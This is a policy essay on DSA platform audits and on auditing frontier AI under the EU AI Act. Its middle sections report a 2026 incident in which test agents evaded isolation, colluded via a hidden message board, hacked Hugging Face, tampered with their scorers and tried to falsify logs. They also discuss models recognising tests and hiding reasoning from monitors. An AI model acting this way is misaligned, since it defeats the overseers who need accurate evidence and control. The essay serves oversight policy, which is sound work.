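| AliExpress, €550 million, July 2026 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, Articles 34 and 35 | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion | Disclaimer |
| Meta, commitments, November 2026 | Handle reports of illegal content and complaints, Articles 16 and 20 | EY, 2024, for Facebook: no conclusion | Disclaimer |

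The first row is only a partial hit because FTI's criticism was more general than the Commission's. The Commission objected to X's blue checkmarks, which once showed that Twitter had verified an account and which users can now buy. FTI found that X had no established process for detecting manipulative design, but its summary of that finding does not mention the checkmarks.

The second row is a miss even though FTI's report contained evidence of the breach. FTI tried to retrieve advertisements through the programming interface that the Act requires X to provide, and got an error message. It also considered the search results too hard for an average user to handle, but still concluded that X complied. X used that conclusion in its defence. The European Commission replied in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that the failed test alone pointed to a breach.

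The Commission had stronger evidence too. A researcher collected advertisements that X users in France had seen, then looked for them in the archive. In a representative sample of 250, only 58% were in the archive. The Commission's staff also found that X deliberately delayed each search report by 200 seconds, although its system could deliver a report in 15 seconds. An auditor with access to X's systems could have run both tests.

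The Commission sent X its preliminary findings on all three duties on 12 July 2024, about six weeks before FTI finished its audit, so FTI's conclusions were not predictions either. In 2025, BDO withheld conclusions on all three duties.

The AliExpress case shows the possible consequences of an audit disclaimer. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026), the marketplace failed, among other things, to assess realistically whether it had enough staff to review potentially illegal products. An auditor could have compared the number of products awaiting review with the number that staff could check in a day. Corder's *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026) reports that AliExpress considers the fine disproportionate and says it does not reflect the improvements the company has made.

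The fine covers conduct until at least June 2025, so AliExpress's second audit, by a different firm, is also relevant. KPMG attributes that year's missing conclusions on systemic risk to investigations of social media platforms. The new auditor may therefore have graded AliExpress on systemic risk, but KPMG does not break down these grades by service.

The Commission's preliminary findings on protecting minors add a hit at Pornhub and a miss at Stripchat, but there are still far too few cases to estimate a detection rate. Even if the three graded duties at X were independent and the partial hit counted as a full one, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 1% to 91%. All three grades also come from one auditor at one company. The comparison covers only breaches that the Commission chose to pursue, so it leaves out any that both the auditor and the Commission missed.

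### Why the results improved

The share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, and there are at least four possible reasons.

The most welcome explanation for the fall in negative audit conclusions is better compliance. KPMG found that negative conclusions on recommendation systems fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the provision, to zero. Most companies now disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, but auditors remarked that many still say too little about how much each factor counts. One auditor might treat that as a breach and another might only comment on it, so softer grading could also explain some of the fall.

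Changes of auditor can explain little of the fall in the average negative share, because only two of the 19 original services changed auditors. If X's negative share had fallen from 20% to zero, the average across 20 services would have fallen by one percentage point.

Missing conclusions could matter much more. Suppose auditors grade 100 duties and give 11 negative conclusions. The next year, the only change is that they withhold a conclusion on five of those 11. The negative share falls from 11% to 6.3% (6 out of 95), almost exactly the fall that KPMG reported. Compliance therefore need not have improved, though missing conclusions are unlikely to account for the whole change.

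Other changes made the results look worse. In 2024, FTI Consulting could not assess how X treated reports from trusted flaggers, because the authorities had not yet recognised any flaggers. By 2025 auditors had real cases to examine, and they reached negative conclusions much more often on whether companies gave those reports priority, though companies may have been just as badly prepared the year before.

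A fairer comparison would include only services with the same auditor in both years, and only duties that received a conclusion in both. To tell whether compliance improved or grading became more lenient, a second firm could regrade the evidence from both years without knowing which year it came from.

Outside measurements would help even more. Researchers could repeat the French test of X's advertising archive every year, or send platforms the same set of reports and time the replies. If the grades improved but these measurements didn't, more lenient audits would be the more likely explanation.

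### How the Commission uses the audits

In its decision on X, the European Commission says that audits inform its supervision but that it need not accept their outcome "at face-value". It used FTI's observations as evidence against X and gave FTI's positive conclusion no weight. This selective use of the audit is reasonable, because a failed test is better evidence than an overall conclusion that doesn't take the failure into account.

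X also objected that using companies' risk assessments as evidence creates bad incentives, presumably because a company that records a problem helps prove the case against itself. The Commission did not accept this, but the concern is real, and it also applies to what staff tell an auditor.

Audits seem to have played little part in the other cases. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists no audit among its evidence. On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, and noted that this risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, but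 no audit. Both lists of evidence may be incomplete.

The European Commission's evaluation of the Act could change the audit duty, but this does not look like a priority. The Commission is accepting evidence from 4 December 2026 to 22 January 2027. The provisions it says it will examine include those on reporting illegal content, complaints, out-of-court disputes, codes of conduct and legal representatives. Changes to the codes would affect what auditors have to check. Anyone can reply, but the Commission does not invite audit firms by name.

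Amazon's *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, written after the company's first audit, asks for clearer and more standardised criteria. The cost of auditing is probably hardest to justify for Wikimedia, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, which must pay for a full audit every year just as Google does. The Act limits the Commission's supervisory fee according to a company's income, but it doesn't limit the auditor's bill.

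Skipping the audit for a year after a good result would reduce the burden, but it could leave problems undetected. Wikipedia had a good result in 2024, so under this rule it would not have been audited in 2025, when the auditor found the most problems.

### Answering an auditor in public

An AI law should copy the duty to reply within a month and to give reasons for refusing any of the auditor's recommendations. A frontier AI developer will sometimes be right to refuse, such as when an auditor recommends a safety test that newer research has shown to be useless. Other experts can judge the refusal only if they can read both sides, so the auditor should be able to publish a short response.

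Each finding should stay open until an auditor has tested the fix. If the developer changes auditors, the new auditor should take over the list of open findings. The new auditor should have to give evidence before closing a finding that the developer rejected, so that changing auditors cannot make the finding disappear.

Developers should not make the final decision about their most important safeguards. If an auditor finds that users can easily get past a filter against biological weapons, and the developer declines to strengthen it, a regulator should decide the dispute within weeks. The developer should not release a more capable model in the meantime. The law could require action plans like those in Article 75, but without waiting for a formal finding of breach, which took the Commission almost two years in X's case.

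Three months is also too long to keep a serious finding from the regulator, so the auditor should report it immediately. The public version may need to wait, because publishing a working way to defeat a filter would help attackers. Security researchers often give a company a set time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and the same practice would suit AI audits.

Legislators should also plan how to find out whether the audits work. To estimate the auditors' detection rate to within ten percentage points, they would need about 96 confirmed breaches on which an auditor had reached a conclusion. The Commission's fines have so far provided three such cases. A regulator could learn much faster by repeating the auditors' work on a random sample of their conclusions each year.

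## Where platform harms and catastrophic AI risks differ

The Digital Services Act's audit rules suit harms that occur every day on services used by millions of people. Most of the catastrophes covered by AI developers' safety frameworks have never happened, and they could begin before a model has any users. Several of the audit rules therefore don't work as intended for these risks, though most of those rules can be fixed.

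An incident from July 2026 illustrates most of the differences. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The incident was far from a catastrophe, since the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face and none from OpenAI's customers.

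### Rare events

A platform makes millions of moderation decisions a year, so an auditor can learn a lot from a sample. Article 12 of the delegated regulation requires a representative sample. The European Commission explains in recital 33 that the sample should lead to the same conclusion as examining all the evidence would. This approach doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because even the complete evidence contains no example of it. An auditor who read every log from the past year and found nothing would still know little about the risk in the next year.

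Statisticians have a shortcut, called the rule of three, for what a run of successes can prove. Suppose each test has the same chance *p* of failure, independent of the others. The chance that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

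| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would mean in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Sixty tests may be enough for a duty such as answering complaints on time, but they are far too few for a failure that must almost never happen. Even after 30,000 tests without a failure, a developer's agents could still fail 100 times a day if they carry out a million tasks a day. That might be acceptable for wrong answers, but not for attempted break-ins.

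The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real conditions and do not affect each other. Both assumptions failed in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and together they achieved things that no single agent could have. An auditor who tested 30,000 agents one at a time would have missed this, and if the agents were secretly communicating, the tests would not have been independent.

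The choice of tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An auditor who used easier tasks would probably have got a much more reassuring result.

Auditors can sample warning signs even when they can't sample catastrophes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents using a message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. An auditor could examine many such decisions. Suppose a developer had 40 serious alerts in a year and an auditor found that staff had misjudged eight. If those alerts were typical, the true error rate would be between 9% and 36%. That range is wide, but even a 9% error rate would be a reason to change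 the procedure.

This works only if the company notices and records the warning signs. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months later. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers. An AI law should require the log, and the auditor should search a sample of the raw records for incidents missing from it.

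Fewer warning signs would not necessarily mean less risk, though. Nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, and a more capable model might produce fewer visible near misses.

### Harm before release

Under Article 3 of the delegated regulation, each audit covers a past period. That is reasonable for a platform like YouTube, which changes little between May and November. AI developers replace their main products far more often. In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had just reviewed Argon's safety documents, and he admits in *AI #192* (2026) that Carbon largely invalidated his review. By 19 November, Google had added two more models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had new ones too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

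If an AI audit had followed Google Play's timetable, a report published in November 2026 would have covered only the year to May, before any of these releases.

Harm can also begin before a release, or without one. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the July attack. The first entry on the message board dates from 12 May, during a training run, and an agent first reached the internet two weeks later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the incident.

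The Act partly addresses this by requiring a risk assessment before the launch of a feature likely to have a critical impact. An AI law could copy that duty, but it would need earlier triggers. A rule about launches would not have applied to a model that OpenAI did not release. Even an assessment before each model's first internal use might have come too late, since the agents began communicating during training. Developers should therefore assess the risks before a large training run and at fixed points during it.

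Someone also has to check these assessments while there is still time to act. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would work inside the company. One of them is Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

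Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. The pilots also lack the continuous coverage of platform audits. If Apollo's team leaves after four months and nobody replaces it, the next dangerous training run could begin the following week.

### Systems that affect their own tests

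If a platform's recommendation system behaves differently in a test environment, someone at the company has made a mistake or is cheating, but an AI model might behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo Research mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. A company can therefore give its auditor misleading results without knowing it.

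The rule of three is even less reassuring if a model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises nine out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining tenth can reveal a problem, so 30,000 clean tests provide no more evidence than 3,000 that the model didn't recognise. The highest plausible failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the auditor may not know how often the model recognised a test.

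Models can also interfere with a test directly. Wijk and colleagues found that in July, agents worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the program that scored them. The agents also researched how to falsify or delete the records of their actions. OpenAI has said that on 19 July agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers.

The regulation's definition of a misstatement can cover this, but the audit risk analysis is harder to fix. Platform auditors ask whether the company's controls would catch an error and whether its staff are telling the truth. An AI auditor has to ask the same questions about the system being tested, which may be able to switch off the controls.

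Auditors can reduce the problem by relying on evidence that the model cannot reach. The developer could store its logs on a separate system that no agent can alter, and the auditor could compare the model's conduct in tests with its conduct in real work. The model's written reasoning can also help. After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning from an earlier training run and found that unauthorised communication between agents had been increasing during the run. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its search tools, so an auditor in June might not have found the same pattern. Models may also learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning.

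Outside tests of AI models can themselves cause harm, a danger that platform auditors rarely face. According to OpenAI, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the security firm Irregular mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted scope 19 times, according to OpenAI. The delegated regulation covers in detail the test environments that companies give their auditors, but it has no safety rules for auditors' own experiments. An AI law would need such rules, and they should be as strict as those for developers.

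### Findings that are dangerous to publish

A platform's audit report contains the auditor's methods, test results and contract. Publishing it may embarrass the company or help a few spammers. But publishing a detailed account of how an AI auditor got past a filter that blocks help with biological weapons would give readers instructions for doing the same.

Sometimes an audit's conclusion alone is hazardous. If an auditor reported that a model could break a widely used form of encryption, attackers would know a weakness existed and start looking for it. AI developers faced this problem in December 2026. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that US agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the weaknesses they had found. The public learned enough to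 take precautions but not enough to carry out an attack, which is roughly what an AI audit report should aim for.

Publishing the tests also makes them less useful. If the questions end up in the training data for the next model, its results may improve even though it is no safer.

The Act already allows redactions for security reasons, so its publication rule needs less change than the rule on sampling. But the authorities must still receive the complete report, and every copy of a dangerous finding is another that could be stolen. It may be safer for the regulator's staff to read the few most sensitive details on the developer's premises than to keep a copy.

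New technical methods could protect both sides' secrets during a test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operator. Both sides approved the code in advance. The model and AVERI's questions entered the enclave in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's internals. However, the pilot tested a small model from 2025 on single questions. Testing a large team of agents this way for several days would be much harder.

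Keeping information secret for safety reasons can also serve a company's own interests. Anthropic redacted METR's separate November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and readers can't tell whether safety or self-interest mattered more. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Every AI auditor should have that right, since an auditor can say "we were not allowed to see the training logs" without helping an attacker.

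### What outsiders can see

Auditors share the work of checking platforms with several other groups. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, write that the Act gives trusted flaggers and "vetted researchers" powers similar to an auditor's. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. Users can also see much of what a platform does, as can journalists who open accounts.

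The delegated regulation relies on outside evidence, both to help auditors examine a company's risk assessment and to raise the "reasonable doubts" that make a test compulsory. There is almost no such evidence for an unreleased AI model, because nobody outside the company can use it. An auditor who relies on outside evidence may therefore never find a reason to doubt the company.

The July attack became public because it had an outside victim. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's computers, outsiders might have learned about the attack much later or not at all.

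Outside investigators may see only part of an incident, even when the developer invites them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the origins of the behaviour in training and the later takeover of OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI did invite them back twice and gave them more data, which they say made their report much stronger. A platform cannot narrow its yearly audit in this way, because the Act fixes the scope.

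The contrast with platforms is one of degree. Outsiders can't see most of a platform's internal decisions either, and they can learn something about an AI developer's secret models from its public ones. For example, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the July attack, and the model was involved in two of the 19 incidents at the UK institute. An auditor could reasonably take this as a reason to doubt a more capable internal model.

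Staff are the best substitute for outside observers, because they see unreleased models every day. An AI law should let them contact the auditor confidentially and protect them from retaliation. The auditor should also speak to some employees the company did not select.

### Where the comparison holds

These differences concern the harm and the technology, but the relationship between the auditor and the company is much the same in both fields. Platforms and AI developers both have open-ended duties, such as taking "effective" measures or having "adequate" safeguards. Both write their own risk assessments and hold most of the evidence needed to check them. Auditors have few potential clients in either field, so they have a strong reason to keep each one.

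Neither platform auditing nor frontier AI auditing has settled standards. Terzis and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act require companies to assess their algorithms without specifying how. They warn that traditional audit firms could fill the gap with their own routines and crowd out more ambitious research methods. The same could happen to AI safety tests, particularly if a law required audits before researchers agreed on what makes a good test.

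The evidence from platform audits on choosing auditors, defining vague terms and grading companies therefore remains relevant even if the harms have nothing in common. If anything, a lenient auditor is more dangerous in AI. A researcher or a Commission decision may expose a platform auditor's mistake within a year or two, but an AI auditor who wrongly concludes that a catastrophe is very unlikely will appear to be right until one happens.

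### Nuclear power and aviation

Some safety-critical industries have more experience than platforms with rare disasters. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that many of its proposals build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, adapted to AI. Nuclear power and aviation are better models than platforms for timing, investigating incidents and, to some extent, dealing with rare events.

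Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving this directly would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual systems. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

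An AI developer could set out its safeguards in the same way, and an auditor could check the reasoning. But the numbers would be much less trustworthy than those for aircraft, because a model that can deceive one monitor may well deceive the next, while aircraft parts don't act together to defeat a backup system.

Nuclear power regulation offers the better model for timing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, where they can watch daily operations. They resemble the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, but the plant's owner does not choose them and cannot make them leave.

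METR's proposal for investigating incidents resembles existing practice in aviation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the agency that certifies aircraft, and its investigators can demand evidence. Pilots can also report near misses confidentially to NASA. An AI law could create equivalents of both, which would give auditors more warning signs to examine.

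Regulators in these industries still depend on information from the companies they oversee. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the US regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. Some nuclear reviews are also less open than platform audits. Operators around the world review each other's plants but keep the reports confidential, while anyone can read how YouTube's auditor graded its compliance with each duty.

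## How EU rules for AI models compare with the platform audit

The EU's main law for frontier AI developers, the AI Act of 2024, doesn't require them to hire an auditor. OpenAI will still need one because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI therefore has to follow both laws, which require quite different kinds of outside scrutiny.

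### OpenAI's first platform audit

The designation rests on OpenAI's own count of ChatGPT search users. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports a monthly average of 159.1 million in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

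Under Article 3(3) of the delegated regulation, OpenAI's first audited period starts four months after notification, and its auditor must finish within a year of that start. The European Commission expects OpenAI to comply with its new duties "by January 2027". MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November instead, but four months from 31 August is the end of December. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the timetable is roughly this:

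- The first audited period starts around 1 January 2027.
- The auditor completes the report by around 1 January 2028.
- OpenAI publishes it by around 1 April 2028.

If the audited period lasts nine months, as YouTube's first one did, a change OpenAI makes to ChatGPT in October 2027 might not appear in a published audit until 2029.

OpenAI also has to choose its advisers carefully now, because any firm that advises it on the new duties in late 2026 would almost certainly fail the 12-month independence rule for the first audit.

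### How much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine

Nobody has settled how much of ChatGPT the audit covers, and there are at least three possible readings. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it searches the web for some answers but not others.

On the narrowest reading, the DSA covers only ChatGPT's search function: how it finds, ranks and cites websites, and which advertisements it shows. A wider reading adds the chat function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and think there is a case for treating chat as one. The widest reading includes the model behind both functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that Article 34 allows scrutiny of the model's design and use even if chat is not a related system, because design choices, starting with the training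 data, affect the information people receive.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT how to lose weight very quickly. If ChatGPT searches the web and summarises what it finds, every reading covers the answer. If it answers from what the model learned in training, the narrowest reading excludes the answer, even though the same model may give the same advice in both cases.

Two arguments support a narrow scope. The user count behind the designation includes only search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. But Snapchat's messages are a separate activity between users, while ChatGPT's search results reach people through the chat. The Commission has also allowed for a wider scope. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's earlier position that large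 AI models could fall under the Act if a company integrated them into a designated service.

OpenAI will first have to decide what "related systems" means in its own risk assessment. If its auditor treats legal interpretation as the company's job, as EY did at Facebook, the auditor could accept a narrow definition without seriously challenging it. The Commission should publish its view before the auditor plans the work.

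Even on the widest reading of its scope, the platform audit leaves out much of OpenAI's business. For example, the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was never part of ChatGPT. Anthropic has no designated service, so it does not need a platform audit, however capable its models become.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider has four main duties:

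- to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Article 55 still does not require audits, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

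The EU published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write a safety framework and assess it at least once every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

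Each year, the company assesses whether its framework is adequate for the risks and whether it has followed the framework, and it records every breach and the reason for it. Homewood and colleagues want an independent reviewer, rather than the company, to carry out the same two reviews, of adequacy and compliance.

The AI Office can at least check some of the work, because signatories must give it an unredacted copy of the framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update must come with a list of changes and the reasons for them. An auditor could use that list to see whether a developer had weakened a promise it was about to break.

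### Outside evaluators and two exceptions

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires qualified, independent evaluators to assess each model for systemic risk, and developers must give them adequate access. That can include access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The platform audit rules don't list specific kinds of access like these, but auditors' general right to all necessary data might cover the same things.

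A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it has already established that the model is about as safe as another model. This exemption avoids repeating weeks of work for a minor update, but a model that matches its predecessor on standard tests may still behave differently in other conditions. Comparing individual test results could also miss what many agents can do together, as in the July attack.

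The second exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform without an auditor is breaking the law. The Code's exception is understandable, since few organisations can evaluate frontier models. But a developer can make its own search fail, for instance by offering evaluators too little time or insisting on a veto over what they publish.

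The drafters seem to have considered a larger role for the regulator. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that the first draft named the AI Office and third parties as possible testers before deployment.

The Code is clearly better than the platform audit on timing. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and must run lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, such as after a given amount of training. If OpenAI released a new model in February 2027, the outside evaluation should come before the release. A public report from the platform audit might not cover that model until more than a year later.

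### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

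The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. A spokesman replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to the German news site KIberblick (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

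But the Commission has to notice a problem before it can act. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the July attack from a company's blog post. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The July amendment requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources, as a European Parliament summary explains. Until it does, the office can probably investigate only a few developers in depth.

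### The two systems compared

The AI Act creates two kinds of outside review: evaluations that the developer arranges under the Code, and evaluations by the AI Office under Article 92. The table compares both with the platform audit.

| | Platform audit | Outside evaluation under the Code | AI Office evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must undergo it** | Every designated service, every year | Signatories with a systemic-risk model, subject to two exceptions | Any provider of a general-purpose model, if the office decides it is necessary |
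| **What the reviewer examines** | The company's compliance with each duty, including how it manages risks | The systemic risks of a model | A model, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks |
| **Who chooses the reviewer** | The company | The company | The Commission, which can appoint independent experts |
| **Access** | All necessary data, systems, staff and premises | Adequate access to the model, such as its internals and versions with few safeguards | The model, including its source code |
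| **Form of the conclusion** | A grade for each duty and an overall opinion | No prescribed grades | No prescribed grades |
| **Publication** | The full report, with limited redactions | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risks | No duty to publish |
| **Duty to respond** | A published reply to every recommendation | No published reply to the evaluator | The Commission can order changes and fine a provider that refuses |

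The AI rules are stronger than the platform audit rules on the model itself and the regulator's powers, but weaker on nearly everything that lets the public check the reviewer's work. A developer can follow the Code fully without publishing anything comparable to a platform's audit report and reply.

The largest gap is in governance. An outside evaluator might find that a model gives dangerous help with biology but not learn that managers had seen the same result a month earlier and approved the release. The AI Office could ask for records of that decision, but no independent reviewer has to look for them every year.

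### The presumption in recital 118

Recital 118 in the AI Act's preamble is meant to keep companies from having to manage the same risks separately under two laws. It covers AI models that are part of a platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. Because that act already requires the company to manage the service's risks, the company is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge in the model.

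ChatGPT is an obvious candidate for this presumption, but it leaves a lot uncovered.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks to which the Code gives particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation overlaps with the platform rules on elections, and weapons might count as a public security risk. Loss of control does not clearly fit any of the platform risks. The exception for uncovered risks should apply to it, but somebody has to identify the risk first, and a platform auditor has little reason to look for it.

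The platform rules on systemic risk have no real equivalent of the duties to report serious AI incidents and protect a model from theft, so those duties should continue to apply in full.

OpenAI also sells access to its models to businesses, which build them into their own products. An audit of ChatGPT provides little evidence about those products, so the presumption should not extend to them.

The presumption also depends on which rules apply to a company, not on whether the company follows them. OpenAI could rely on it from January 2027, a year before its auditor has to reach any conclusion. The recital does not withdraw the presumption from a company whose auditor finds its risk management inadequate.

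A recital cannot remove a duty that Article 55 imposes, so the danger is mostly that the Commission or a court reads Article 55 too leniently. The first signs are reassuring. The spokesman warned about recalls eleven days after ChatGPT's designation, so the Commission evidently doesn't think the designation exempts OpenAI's models from the AI Act.

The July amendment may help too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems integrated into designated services. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that this includes systems that are themselves the designated service, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against ChatGPT, so it can compare OpenAI's answers under both laws.

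### What the Commission could add without a new law

The Code of Practice is the easiest place to start because the AI Office can encourage changes to it. The most useful change would be for an outsider to carry out the yearly assessment of each developer's framework. The Code already mentions outside assurance for a company's board where appropriate, so this would strengthen an existing idea. A revised Code could also require developers to publish the evaluator's terms, a summary of its findings and their reply.

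The AI Act has no equivalent of the rule that makes audits compulsory for platforms that sign a voluntary code, and a developer could avoid the audit by leaving the Code. Providers can also rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. If the standard omits the Code's audit clauses, they could disappear a few years after developers accept them.

The Commission could issue **guidelines** that explain existing terms, including what counts as a reasonable search for an evaluator, and state that recital 118 does not excuse a developer from outside evaluation. This would take little time and few resources, but guidelines cannot create a new duty.

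Delegated acts are more promising for ChatGPT than for AI models in general. Under Article 37(7) of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can change its own audit rules. It could require auditors to test language models directly, instead of leaving most tests to their judgement, and could do this before OpenAI's auditor begins. Its powers under the AI Act are narrower. It can update the list of technical documents that providers must keep, and could add records of who reviewed a model and on what terms, but it cannot use that power to make providers hire an auditor.

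Under the AI Act, the closest thing to an auditor whom the developer does not choose is an independent expert who evaluates models on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can set the procedure for selecting these experts through implementing acts, which set out how to apply a law. It could build a list of approved experts now and use them to supplement its small staff. However, Article 92 allows these evaluations only to assess compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, and does not provide for a routine yearly audit.

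The rest needs new legislation, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can pass. It would have to require every frontier developer to undergo a yearly governance audit, publish the full report and respond to it. It would also have to give private auditors a legal right to question staff and impose a levy to pay for them.

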